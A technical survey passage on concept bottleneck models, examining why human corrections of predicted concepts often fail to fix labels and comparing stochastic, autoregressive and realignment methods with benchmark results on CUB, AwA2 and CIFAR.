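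A direct test would compare heads that divide the same total weight differently. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) approximate this test by removing the weight from a single concept. They created images of two types of robot, distinguished by features such as foot shape. The encoder did no better than chance at detecting one relevant concept, whether the robot has knees. Correcting all the concepts raised the accuracy of an ordinary model by about 8 percentage points. When a constraint forced the weight on "has knees" to zero, accuracy before correction rose, but correcting all the concepts added only 1 to 2 points.

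One correction can also be effective in the ordinary model when a concept has no substitutes. With a complete set of seven concepts, the model classified 84.5% of robots correctly before correction, 91.8% after at most one correction per robot and 92.0% after all corrections. The full set of 7,680 robots contains every combination of body parts, so no part implies another. The result fits the redundancy explanation, but this is a favourable case, with few concepts, one very unreliable detector and a rule that picks the concepts most likely to change the label.

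A sparse head, which uses only a few concepts, helps little unless the person correcting it knows which concepts it uses. In the example with four yellow concepts, a head that puts all its weight on one of them needs only one correction if the person chooses that concept, but correcting any of the others has no effect. A person who picks among the four at random needs 2.5 corrections on average, barely better than the three that the evenly spread head needs. The sparse head is also more fragile. If exactly one of the four concepts is wrong, the spread head is always right, while the sparse head is wrong if it uses that concept.

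The result with 32 concepts suggests that a sparser head on CUB would lose little accuracy when the concepts are correct. It does not show how a few corrections would affect such a head's predictions, because Kazhdan and colleagues retrained the classifier for each number of corrected concepts.

### Why correcting whole groups isn't enough

Correcting a whole group of concepts together helps when they exclude each other. If the model predicts "grey belly" for a bird with a yellow belly, correcting only "yellow belly" leaves both colors marked as present in the input to the prediction head.

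The most correlated concepts on CUB describe the same colour on neighbouring parts, and each part has its own group. The four yellow concepts in the example belong to four groups, so a person who corrects groups still has to make three corrections. Singhi and colleagues needed 13 corrections even though each one corrected a group.

Correcting concepts in groups also doesn't obviously reduce the error more per concept. When Shin and colleagues corrected concepts in random order on CUB, halving the error took about as many concepts with groups as without.

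### When correlation helps

Correlation can also make corrections more effective. Raman and colleagues trained concept embedding models on coloured digits and varied how closely the colour matched the number. Corrections improved accuracy more when the correlation was stronger.

This is compatible with the argument about shared errors. When each digit has its own colour, correcting the colour gives the head a second source of evidence about the digit, which it doesn't get when colour and number are unrelated. That evidence is most useful when the encoder has the number right or is unsure of it. On CUB, by contrast, a single shadow can cause the encoder to make errors about several parts of the bird at once. Correlation between concepts therefore weakens corrections mainly when the concepts' errors also coincide.

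### Other explanations for a weak response

The way the head was trained may matter more than the missing updates. A sequential head is trained on the encoder's estimates, so it may learn to give little weight to concepts that the encoder often gets wrong. If the encoder predicts a concept no better than chance, the head may give it no weight at all, in which case correcting that concept would not change the prediction.

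In the CUB experiments of Singhi and colleagues, training the head on true concepts increased the area under the accuracy curve by about 8%, while updating the uncorrected concepts increased it by only 2%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the head's training, because the area includes the end of the curve, where every concept is known. A different head can still raise accuracy there, but there are no concepts left to update. Even so, missing updates alone are unlikely to fully explain the weak response to corrections.

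Leakage can have a similar effect to shared errors. If the soft values of many concepts together carry a hidden signal for the wrong species, correcting one concept leaves most of that signal in place. Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing a model's concept estimates with its own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change the answers, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing other information in the estimates. When CLIP had labelled the concepts or a language model had chosen them, accuracy fell by about as much as it did when they entered the true values. With concepts chosen and labelled by hand, or with the complete set, true values helped more than the model's own answers. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty about whether a concept is present, so the test doesn't show that the extra information was a hidden signal for the label.

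On CUB, Huang and colleagues found that a concept embedding model gained less from being given the true concepts than a standard model did. They suggest that information bypassing the concepts makes a model less responsive to corrections, but warn that their result does not measure this leakage directly.

Models with little leakage can also respond slowly to corrections, so leakage cannot be the whole explanation. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that when a person corrects only a few concept groups, models with hard concepts improve much more slowly than the models it proposes, especially on AwA2. The models with hard concepts catch up only after many corrections.

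Missing concepts are another possible cause. In one experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, the concept list covered only the foot shapes seen in training, and 40% of test robots had feet of other shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With the complete concept set, the figures were 91% and 93%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* similarly found that corrections changed little on two datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, whose concepts are weak predictors of the label.

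Missing concepts, however, lower accuracy at the end of an intervention curve. On CUB, a linear classifier given all the true concepts reaches 96.4%, so missing information can explain only the last few points, not why the curve takes 13 corrections to reach 90%.

People also sometimes correct concepts that have little effect on the head's output. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* concludes that its models mostly relied on different concepts from the ones participants adjusted. Such a correction can leave the prediction wrong even if all the other concepts are right.

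### An experiment that would separate the causes

A clean test would use hard concepts that fully determine the label and a head trained on their true values. This would rule out missing concepts, remove the hidden signals that soft values can carry, and give the head the same kind of input that corrections supply. The experimenter would then independently vary whether concept errors occur together, whether the head spreads its weight across concepts, and whether the model updates the other concepts after a correction. The test would measure how many wrong concepts a person has to correct before a misclassified image gets the right label, not counting confirmations of concepts that were already right.

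If the usual explanation is right, correcting one concept should often leave the prediction wrong only when concept errors occur together, the final layer spreads its weight across many concepts, and the other concept predictions stay fixed after the correction. Changing any one of these conditions should make this failure less common, although if the final layer uses only a few concepts, the person would also have to pick the right one to correct.

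On CUB, an experimenter can easily make errors coincide less often by shuffling the encoder's predictions among photographs of the same species, separately for each concept. These photographs share concept labels, so each concept's error rate stays the same, but errors caused by one bad photograph no longer fall on the same image. Mistakes that the encoder makes on nearly every photograph of a species would still coincide.

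Published experiments cover parts of this design. Vandenhirtz and colleagues built synthetic data with adjustable dependence between concepts, and compared models that update the other concepts after a correction with models that don't. Skirzyński and colleagues isolated leakage and missing concepts. They don't list correlation among the properties researchers can control, although their generator could produce it by varying how often each combination of body parts appears. Neither study varies how evenly the head spreads its weight over redundant concepts, so their results cannot show how much of the weak response each cause explains.

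## Modelling the covariance of concepts with a Gaussian

Vandenhirtz and colleagues designed the stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) to include the within-image covariance that a standard model lacks. For each image, the SCBM predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over all the concept logits. After a correction, the covariance matrix determines how far the logit of each uncorrected concept moves, and computing these changes takes only a few matrix operations.

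### A distribution over logits

An SCBM replaces the encoder's fixed vector of logits with a random one:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), and cᵢ | ηᵢ ~ Bernoulli(σ(ηᵢ)).

Here μ(x) contains the expected logit of each concept and Σ(x) contains the logits' variances and covariances. To produce a set of concept values for an image, the model draws a vector of logits η from the Gaussian, then independently samples each concept as present with probability σ(ηᵢ). Any dependence between concepts therefore comes from the shared draw of η. If the logits for a yellow belly and a yellow breast are positively correlated, a draw with a high value for one usually has a high value for the other.

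The idea comes from image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a line of 21 pixels whose middle seven are either all on or all off, with equal chance. A model that treats the pixels as independent can at best give each of the seven a 50% chance of being on, so it gives each correct pattern a probability of (1/2)⁷, or a log-likelihood of −4.85. A model that treats the seven as correlated can approach a probability of 1/2, or a log-likelihood of −0.69. In the paper's experiment, the trained models reached −4.87 without covariance and −0.93 with it.

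The coin tosses weaken the dependence, because two coins with the same bias can still land differently. If two logits have a mean of 0, a variance of 4 and a correlation of 1, the concepts have a correlation of only about 0.39. The tosses agree reliably only when the logits are extreme. Representing two concepts that always agree in an ambiguous photograph therefore requires unlimited variance. When Monteiro and colleagues modelled their line of pixels, the covariance grew until it caused numerical overflow, so they trained the mean first and stopped training early.

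### Training the covariance

A covariance matrix has to be positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of the logits has a positive variance. A network that outputs the entries of Σ freely could break this condition. The SCBM instead outputs a lower-triangular matrix L and computes Σ = LLᵀ, the Cholesky decomposition. L also makes sampling easy, since η = μ + Lε has the right distribution if ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. All the randomness is in ε, so gradients can pass through μ and L during training. With 112 concepts, L has 6,328 entries on and below the diagonal.

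The concept loss is the negative log-probability of the image's true concept values. Computing that probability exactly would mean averaging over the whole Gaussian, which has no closed form, so the model averages over M samples:

−log p(c | x) ≈ −log [ (1/M) Σₘ Πᵢ p(cᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾) ].

Vandenhirtz and colleagues use 100 samples, though 10 also worked well on CUB. The product over concepts is inside the average, so the loss is low when all the concepts are right at once in some samples. This rewards the model for learning covariance, which the usual concept loss does not do.

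Each CUB photograph is labelled with only one set of concept values, so the training data don't include the other values an ambiguous photograph might have had. The model has to learn the dependence between concepts by generalising across images. Monteiro and colleagues found that this can work on lung scans that four radiologists had outlined separately. They trained on one outline per scan and compared the model's samples with all four. The distance between samples and outlines was 0.365 for the model with covariance and 0.734 for the same model without it.

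The label head of an SCBM receives hard concepts. The model samples vectors of zeros and ones, passes each through the head and averages the predictions. A sampled 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which passes the hard value forward but computes gradients using a smooth approximation. The encoder and the head can then train jointly.

A final term in the loss penalises the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix Σ⁻¹. A zero entry means that two logits are independent once all the others are known, so the penalty favours explaining the correlations with few direct links between concepts. For example, the colours of the belly and crown might be correlated only because both are related to the bird's primary colour. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' printed formula sums the signed entries, so large negative entries would lower the loss. *Residual Stochastic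 Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids this by taking absolute values. In tests on CUB, the strength of the penalty made little difference, although the model overfitted slightly without it.

### One covariance matrix or one for each image

The SCBM has two versions. The per-image version, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues call amortised, predicts a new Σ(x) for each photograph. The global version learns a single Σ for the whole dataset, and a person can inspect this matrix as a 112 × 112 map of how the concepts are related.

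The per-image version better matches the dependence between concepts within an image, which on CUB comes from uncertainty about the species. The candidate species vary between photographs, so belly and crown can be strongly correlated in one and unrelated in another.

With a global matrix, a given shift in the belly logit moves the breast logit by the same amount in every photograph. The probability still changes by different amounts, because the sigmoid is flat at the extremes. A shift of 2.4 raises a logit of −0.5 from a probability of 0.38 to 0.87, but it raises a logit of 4 only from 0.98 to just under 1. This gives some protection to concepts the model already predicts correctly, though the same shift would still raise a concept correctly marked as absent, with a logit of −4, from a probability of 0.02 to 0.17.

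Vandenhirtz and colleagues initialise the global matrix with the empirical covariance of the data, so it initially describes correlation across the dataset. Most of this correlation may come from differences between images, and training has to reduce it to the correlation within individual images. They recommend the per-image version unless there is good reason to think the dependence is the same for all inputs.

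### Passing on a correction

Suppose a person corrects a set of concepts s, leaving the set u uncorrected. The model chooses new logits ηₛ for the corrected concepts and then applies the standard formulas for conditioning a Gaussian:

new μᵤ = μᵤ + Σᵤₛ Σₛₛ⁻¹ (ηₛ − μₛ)

new Σᵤᵤ = Σᵤᵤ − Σᵤₛ Σₛₛ⁻¹ Σₛᵤ.

The first formula multiplies the surprise, ηₛ − μₛ, by the slope of a linear regression of the uncorrected logits on the corrected ones. The second reduces the uncertainty about the uncorrected concepts. The model then samples values for those concepts and passes them to the head. It passes the person's answers as exact zeros and ones, so the new logits ηₛ affect only the uncorrected concepts.

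For two concepts with equal variances, the slope is simply the correlation between their logits. Let the belly logit have a mean of −1 and the breast logit a mean of −0.5, with a variance of 4 for both and a correlation of 0.8. A person reports that the belly is yellow, and the model sets its logit to +2. The new mean for the breast is

−0.5 + 0.8 × (2 − (−1)) = 1.9.

The probability at the mean rises from 0.38 to 0.87, so one correction has fixed two concepts. The variance of the breast logit falls from 4 to 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44. With a correlation of 0.2, the mean would reach only 0.1, a probability of 0.52, and the variance would barely change. (The model actually uses the probability averaged over the whole Gaussian, which is less extreme. With a correlation of 0.8, it rises from about 0.42 to 0.82.)

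### How far to move the corrected logit

The value of +2 in this example was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If the model had set the belly logit to +5, the mean for the breast would have been 4.3. A person reports only "present" or "absent", so the model needs a rule for converting that answer into a logit.

The percentile rule sometimes shifts a concept in the wrong direction, and in an SCBM that error would spread to every correlated concept. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require that the shift not make the corrected concept's true value less likely than it was at the predicted mean, and that it not be so large that it overrides everything the model predicted about the other concepts.

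Their confidence-region rule meets both requirements by making the person's answers as likely as possible while staying within a region of plausible logits around the mean. The region contains the logits ηₛ for which

(ηₛ − μₛ)ᵀ Σₛₛ⁻¹ (ηₛ − μₛ) ≤ χ²,

where χ² is the 99th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per corrected concept. A further constraint allows each logit to move only towards the person's answer.

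For a single concept with standard deviation τ, the condition is (η − μ)² / τ² ≤ 6.63. A higher logit always makes "present" more likely, so the rule moves the logit to the upper edge of the region, √6.63 ≈ 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. The size of this shift doesn't depend on the mean. If the belly logit has a standard deviation of 2, the rule raises it by 5.15 whether its mean is −1 or +3, even though at +3 the model already gives a yellow belly a probability of about 95%. The breast logit therefore also shifts by the same amount whether the correction confirms a confident prediction or fixes a serious mistake.

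Exact Bayesian conditioning on the answer would behave differently. In a standard concept bottleneck model this isn't possible, because, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out, the model does not define how the logit is distributed given the concept's true value. An SCBM does define it. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of the logit given "present" is proportional to σ(η) N(η; μ, τ²), and its mean is higher than μ by

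τ² × E[σ(η)(1 − σ(η))] / E[σ(η)].

The mean of a correlated logit then moves by this amount times the regression slope. The table compares the two approaches in cases where the person reports that the belly is yellow. The belly and breast logits again have variances of 4 and a correlation of 0.8, and the breast logit has a mean of −0.5.

| Belly logit before | Shift by exact conditioning | Shift by the 99% rule | Breast mean after exact conditioning | Breast mean after the 99% rule |
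|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (probability 0.05) | 2.40 | 5.15 | 1.42 | 3.62 |
| −1 (0.27) | 1.60 | 5.15 | 0.78 | 3.62 |
| +1 (0.73) | 0.87 | 5.15 | 0.19 | 3.62 |
| +3 (0.95) | 0.36 | 5.15 | −0.21 | 3.62 |

In the last row, the probability of a yellow breast is 0.45 under exact conditioning but 0.97 under the rule. The exact shift cannot exceed τ², because σ(1 − σ) is smaller than σ, so the rule overshoots whenever the standard deviation is below 2.58. The rule also removes too much uncertainty about the other concepts, because it treats the corrected logit as known exactly, when "present" only makes high logits more likely.

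The rule is more discriminating when a person corrects several concepts, because the concepts share one budget. To make the person's answers as likely as possible, the rule uses more of the budget on the concepts that the model had most wrong. The region also extends further in directions that agree with the correlations. Suppose two logits have a correlation of 0.8 and the model is equally wrong about both. Each logit moves by 2.88 standard deviations if the person's answers agree with the correlation, but by only 0.96 if they go against it (one concept present, the other absent).

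Exact conditioning is only as accurate as the Gaussian it starts from. If training leaves the covariance too small, overshooting might even compensate. The model could approximate exact conditioning with the samples it already has, by weighting each sampled η by how likely it makes the person's answer. With many corrections, though, a few samples would get nearly all the weight. Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared only the percentile rule and their own confidence-region rule on CUB, not exact conditioning. The percentile rule was effective, but the confidence region did better. The confidence level made little difference, though higher levels did slightly better.

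A later comparison is less favourable to the confidence region. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) tested four rules on CUB, including a "hard" rule that sets the concept's probability to almost exactly 0 or 1, and a fixed rule that sets it to 0.05 or 0.95. The table shows the area under the label-accuracy curve, as a percentage of the maximum.

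| Rule | Global, most uncertain first | Global, random order | Per-image, most uncertain first | Per-image, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 96.71 | 90.85 | 96.46 | 92.34 |
| Confidence region | 96.30 | 89.63 | 96.64 | 92.04 |
| Percentile | 95.70 | 90.13 | 96.53 | 92.30 |
| Fixed 0.05 or 0.95 | 94.53 | 83.90 | 96.53 | 90.99 |

The confidence region is the best rule in only one of the four columns, and Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that no rule is best overall. In a random order, most corrections confirm what the model had already predicted correctly, so a shift that ignores the model's confidence should do the most harm there. The label accuracies fit this, since the hard rule beats the confidence region in both random columns, but the confidence region was slightly ahead on concept accuracy in random order, which does not fit.

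### How well the model responds to corrections

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the SCBM on synthetic data, CUB and CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each result. They compared it with a hard concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model and an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one after another. All the models had the same backbone and a linear label head, and the simulated expert corrected the most uncertain concept first. This is how accurately they predicted the label before any correction:

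| Model | Synthetic | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck model | 58.38% | 67.72% | 69.73% |
| Concept embedding model | 58.01% | 69.60% | 72.24% |
| Autoregressive model | 59.60% | 69.24% | 68.88% |
| SCBM, global covariance | 58.39% | 68.19% | 70.74% |
| SCBM, per-image covariance | 58.96% | 69.87% | 71.66% |

The per-image SCBM beats the hard model on all three datasets, by about two points on each of the image datasets. Its lead over the concept embedding model on CUB is smaller than the variation between seeds. Vandenhirtz and colleagues claim only that modelling the dependence does not reduce accuracy, and the results support this.

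The differences are clearer after corrections. On all three datasets, the SCBMs improved faster in both concept and label accuracy, with the biggest advantage in the first few corrections. The autoregressive model also improved faster than the hard model, but it matched or overtook the SCBMs only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute to its independently trained head. The concept embedding model responded less well to corrections, but they had left out the simulated corrections usually used to train such models, so that no method would be trained on corrections before the test.

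The synthetic data suit the SCBM unusually well. Vandenhirtz and colleagues draw 100 concept logits from a Gaussian in which ten hidden factors account for most of the covariance. A concept is present if its logit is positive, and a random network with added noise turns the logits into 1,500 input features. The models identify the concepts with only 61–62% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Since the input gives so little information about the concepts, most of their covariance across the dataset remains once the input is known, and a few corrections reveal a good deal about the ten factors. This was the only dataset on which the global SCBM responded slightly better to corrections than the per-image version, as one would expect when the data have a fixed covariance.

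CUB and CIFAR-10 are harder tests because the dependence between their concepts may not be Gaussian. The per-image version did better on both. It also did well on CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes and 892 concepts labelled by CLIP. On CIFAR-10, however, when concepts were corrected in random order, the first few corrections improved the concept predictions without a matching gain in label accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to noise in CLIP's labels.

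The SCBM also processes the test set about as quickly as a standard model, while the autoregressive model takes 15 times as long because it samples its concepts in sequence. Training times per epoch are about the same for all the models.

Two later experiments on CUB repeat the comparison between the per-image SCBM and a hard concept bottleneck model before correction. The SCBM led by 1.2 points in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment and by 1.7 points in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared with 2.2 in the original. The global version's results are less consistent, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured it at 65.5%, nearly two points below the hard model. All three papers have authors in common, so these are not fully independent replications.

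### Adding covariance to a trained model

Training an SCBM from scratch is not always possible, for example when a hospital has a model that regulators have already approved. The post-hoc SCBM of Hoffmann and colleagues leaves such a model unchanged and adds one linear layer that predicts the covariance. The existing encoder supplies the means, and training updates only the new layer, using the usual SCBM loss. Users can recover exactly the original predictions by switching the covariance off.

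Training the added layer for a global covariance on CUB took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a full SCBM. Label accuracy before correction rose from 67.4% to 68.4%, while concept accuracy stayed at 94.9%. The encoder and head were frozen, so the gain must come from averaging the head's predictions over samples in which the concepts vary together.

The area under the accuracy curve rose from 95.5% for the original model to 96.8%, about the same as for a full SCBM with a global covariance (96.7%). But the full SCBM improves faster over the first few corrections, which are the ones a person is most likely to make, so fitting the means and the covariance together seems to help. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a version of their layer on simulated corrections, and it overtook the full SCBM on label accuracy after about 20 corrections. Training it took almost four hours,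 which removes the advantage in speed. They tested all these models only on CUB.

### Extending the covariance to a residual channel

Covariance between the named concepts cannot make up for concepts that are missing from the list. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, published in October 2026, adds a residual channel to the SCBM, a set of extra binary variables with no human-readable meaning. The model places one Gaussian over the concept logits z_c and the residual logits z_r together, with the covariance matrix

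Σ = [ Σ_cc, Σ_cr ; Σ_rc, Σ_rr ].

The block Σ_cr describes how the concepts and the residual variables depend on each other. When a person corrects a concept, the same conditioning formula updates the other concepts and the residual variables. In earlier models with a residual channel, a correction usually left the channel unchanged, so evidence for the wrong label could remain there.

Ideally, the residual variables depend moderately on the concepts. If they are independent of the concepts, correcting a concept does not change them, and if the dependence is very strong, they mostly repeat information the concepts already provide. The residual variables are not supervised directly but learn from the label loss and a loss that keeps the model responsive to corrections. For corrected concepts, the model returns to using the 5th and 95th percentiles, the rule that the confidence region was meant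 to replace.

The experiments used reduced versions of two datasets, with 22 of the 112 concepts on CUB and 9 of the 85 on AwA2. The residual SCBM had 20 residual variables. The table shows label accuracy before any correction:

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Hard concept bottleneck model | 47.9% | 68.2% |
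| SCBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The SCBM is only about a point better than the hard model on CUB and nearly level with it on AwA2. The residual SCBM beats the SCBM by 19 points on CUB and 23 on AwA2. On AwA2, it is far more accurate than a linear classifier given all nine concepts, so it must be using information about the animal that those concepts don't contain. The concept embedding model is just as accurate on AwA2 without modelling covariance. This suggests that most of the gain before correction comes from the extra capacity, and that the covariance matters mainly once corrections begin. With the full concept lists, the residual SCBM is only slightly more accurate than the SCBM, with 71.8% against 71.3% on CUB and 92.8% against 91.9% on AwA2.

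### Where the Gaussian falls short

Conditioning a Gaussian shifts each logit by a linear function of the corrected logits. Vandenhirtz and colleagues see this as an advantage over more flexible models because the Gaussian scales better and is less prone to overfitting. But a covariance matrix describes only pairwise relationships between concepts. Suppose two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, and a third is present exactly when the first two are both present or both absent. All three pairwise covariances are then zero, so correcting the first two concepts would not shift the third, although together they determine it.

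One-sided relations are also a problem. If one concept implies another, the second must be present whenever the first is, but the absence of the first may be very weak evidence about the second. Under the confidence-region rule, however, marking a concept "absent" lowers a related logit by exactly as much as marking it "present" would raise it. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning separate matrices for co-occurrence, implication and exclusion, of which only the implication matrix is directional.

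The matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. For the 892 concepts on CIFAR-100, L has almost 400,000 entries per image, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues reduced the number of samples from 100 to 10 to save memory. Monteiro and colleagues had faced a much larger matrix with images, where every pixel has its own logits. They replaced the full matrix with Σ = PPᵀ + D, where D is diagonal and P has only a few columns. With ten columns, 892 concepts would need fewer than 10,000 numbers. This form restricts the dependence that the model can represent, and adding columns helps less than one might hope. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks (2025)* proves that the effective rank of the covariance grows more slowly than the number of columns, and proposes a more flexible kind of distribution instead.

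The most basic limit is that conditioning cannot use between-image covariance, which an SCBM represents in its predicted means. If the means account for almost all of the correlation between two concepts, Σ(x) can stay close to diagonal, and correcting one concept then barely changes the prediction for the other. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* acknowledges this limit for its own concepts and residual variables, and suggests that future training methods could encourage stronger covariance between them.

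The same thing could happen between ordinary concepts. An encoder that fits its training photographs almost perfectly has little uncertainty left on them, so the loss provides little signal for learning how its errors are related. It may then make several errors together on a difficult test photograph without having learned a covariance that links them. The steep curves on CUB show that SCBMs learn some useful covariance, but they don't show how much of the dependence SCBMs miss.

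Sui and colleagues tested SCBMs on a related problem, predicting labels when some concept predictions are missing. They averaged label accuracy over every level of missing concepts, from none to all, on CUB, images of white blood cells and a synthetic dataset. The SCBM scored 38.5%, compared with 66.5% for an independently trained concept bottleneck model and 70.5% for a jointly trained one. Their own model, which was trained on corrupted concepts, scored 73.7%. When they flipped concepts instead of removing them, the SCBM scored 36.1%, which was better than the standard models (about 29%) but well below their own (57.6%).

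One possible reason for the poor result with missing concepts is that filling them in requires a different kind of covariance. A model that loses its prediction for the breast also loses the image's information about the breast, so correlations across the whole dataset become useful again. Sui and colleagues initialise their relations from these correlations. An SCBM keeps that part of the correlation in its means, where conditioning cannot use it.

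## Learning to update the remaining concepts

A Gaussian can represent only pairwise, linear relations between concept logits. Other methods use neural networks or explicit rules to pass a correction on to the remaining concepts, a step called propagation. Some can represent much more complicated relations, but they differ in how fast they run at test time, how much of the model they replace, and whether a person can see what they have learned.

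### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced the autoregressive concept bottleneck model. It puts the concepts in a fixed order and predicts each one from the image and all the earlier concepts. The probability of a complete set of K concepts is then

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1}).

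Any joint distribution over the concepts can be written as a sequence of predictions, each conditioned on the earlier concepts, so the model makes no assumption about how concepts depend on each other. If a third concept is present exactly when the first two have the same value, its network can learn this because it receives both as inputs. On CUB, each concept has its own two-layer network with 50 hidden units, which receives the earlier concepts and the output of a shared image network. To predict a label, the model samples the full sequence of concepts 200 times and averages the label head's predictions.

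Correcting the first concept in the order is easy, because the model can fix its value and sample the rest as usual. A correction that comes late in the order should also change the earlier concepts, but the model samples those before it reaches the corrected one. It therefore uses importance sampling. It inserts the person's value when it reaches the corrected concept, and gives each sample the weight

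w = Π p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁),

where the product runs over the corrected concepts. Samples whose earlier concepts made the person's answer likely then count for more.

For example, suppose the breast comes before the belly in the order. The model gives a yellow breast a probability of 0.4, and a yellow belly a probability of 0.9 if the breast is yellow and 0.1 if it isn't. A person reports that the belly is yellow. Of the 200 samples, about 80 have a yellow breast and each get a weight of 0.9, while the other 120 or so each get a weight of 0.1. The weighted share with a yellow breast is 72/84, or 0.86, which is what Bayes' theorem gives.

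This works less well when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives a yellow breast a probability of 0.01, but the belly and breast nearly always match (0.99 for a yellow belly if the breast is yellow, 0.001 if it isn't), the probability of a yellow breast after the correction should be 0.91. But there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 samples has a yellow breast, which makes the estimate 0. Drawing more samples reduces this risk but takes longer.

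Havasi and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts, such as "severe fever". They measured how often a model gets *every* concept right for an input:

| Model | CUB, all concepts right | CUB, label right | Hospital, all concepts right | Hospital, label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
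| Hard concept bottleneck model | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Autoregressive model | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The autoregressive model also had the highest accuracy after corrections on both datasets. Some of its 13-point lead in concept accuracy on CUB may come from longer training, since it trained for 200 epochs and the hard model for 150. A model with soft concepts and independent training, whose encoder had the same objective, got all the concepts right on only 48.1% of photographs after 60 epochs, which suggests that training length matters here.

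Average concept accuracy does not reveal this kind of improvement, because an encoder can give each concept about the right probability and still produce combinations that no species has. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared the same two kinds of model on CUB, the averages differed by less than half a point. In the autoregressive model, the share of photographs with every concept right (81.4%) almost equals the share with the right species (81.7%). We would expect this if the model nearly always produced the complete concept profile of one species and made mistakes mainly by choosing the wrong species. Correcting a concept would then work by making some species more likely than others.

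The autoregressive model needs a new encoder, so it cannot be added to an existing model. It is also slow, both in training and in prediction. An epoch of training on CUB took 83 seconds, compared with 51 for the hard model. On the hospital data, where the basic network is tiny, an epoch took 173 seconds, compared with 27.

### Revising the concepts with a small network

In concept realignment, Singhi and colleagues leave the encoder and label head unchanged and insert a small network between them. After each correction, this network takes all the concept values, including the person's answers, and outputs revised ones. The person's answers then replace the network's values for the corrected concepts, so the network cannot change them. The method adds one pass through this network, which has one to three hidden layers.

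Training simulates complete sequences of corrections. It starts with the encoder's predictions for an image, enters the true value of the most uncertain concept, lets the network revise the others, and continues until every concept is correct. The loss compares the network's output with the true concepts at every step:

L(u) = (1/T) Σₜ CE(u(c̃ₜ), c).

Here u is the realignment network, c̃ₜ is the list of concepts after t corrections, T is the total number of corrections and CE is the cross-entropy. Training u requires no annotations beyond the concept labels that the original model used.

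A network that minimises this loss learns the probability of each concept given the encoder's outputs and the corrections so far. It can therefore learn which errors the encoder tends to make together. For example, it can fix a missed yellow breast when a person corrects the belly colour.

The network has no separate input that marks which values came from a person. With soft concepts, these values can often be distinguished from predictions because a person's answers are exactly 0 or 1. But a prediction of 0.999 is almost identical to an answer of 1, even though the encoder may be wrong.

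The order of corrections during training also matters. A network trained with the most uncertain concept corrected first still helped when corrections came in random order, but clearly less than one trained on random orders. Giving the network a memory of the sequence of earlier corrections helped little. Starting each step from the encoder's original predictions worked slightly better than starting from the previous revision.

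These are the approximate numbers of corrections that a sequentially trained model needed with and without realignment. On CUB, each correction covers a group of concepts.

| Dataset and target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, tenfold fall in concept loss | 23 | 11 |
| CUB, 93.9% label accuracy | 24 | 16 |
| AwA2, tenfold fall in concept loss | More than 60 | 16 |
| AwA2, 98% label accuracy | 19 | 12 |

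Singhi and colleagues advertise over 70% fewer corrections, a figure that refers to the concept loss on AwA2. For label accuracy, the reduction is about a third on both datasets. Some of the benefit comes from using the revised concepts to choose which concept to correct next.

Even with realignment, one correction doesn't always fix the label. Singhi and colleagues show two misclassified photographs in detail, and both were still misclassified after one correction. For one of them, a photograph of a crested auklet, realignment more than halved the number of corrections needed.

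Singhi and colleagues attribute the small gains on CelebA to its few, noisy concepts. With only eight concepts, there is also little left to update after the first few corrections.

### Why labels improve less than concepts

Realignment improves concept predictions much more than label predictions. The table shows the resulting changes in the areas under the concept-loss and label-accuracy curves, calculated from the results of Singhi and colleagues.

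| Model | CUB, concept loss | CUB, label accuracy | CelebA, concept loss | CelebA, label accuracy | AwA2, concept loss | AwA2, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | −53% | +2.0% | −4% | +1.3% | −73% | +0.4% |
| Independent | −53% | +0.9% | −4% | +0.7% | −73% | +0.4% |
| Joint | −38% | +1.1% | −42% | +0.3% | −69% | +0.6% |
| Concept embedding model | −47% | +1.5% | −9% | +1.0% | −66% | +0.1% |

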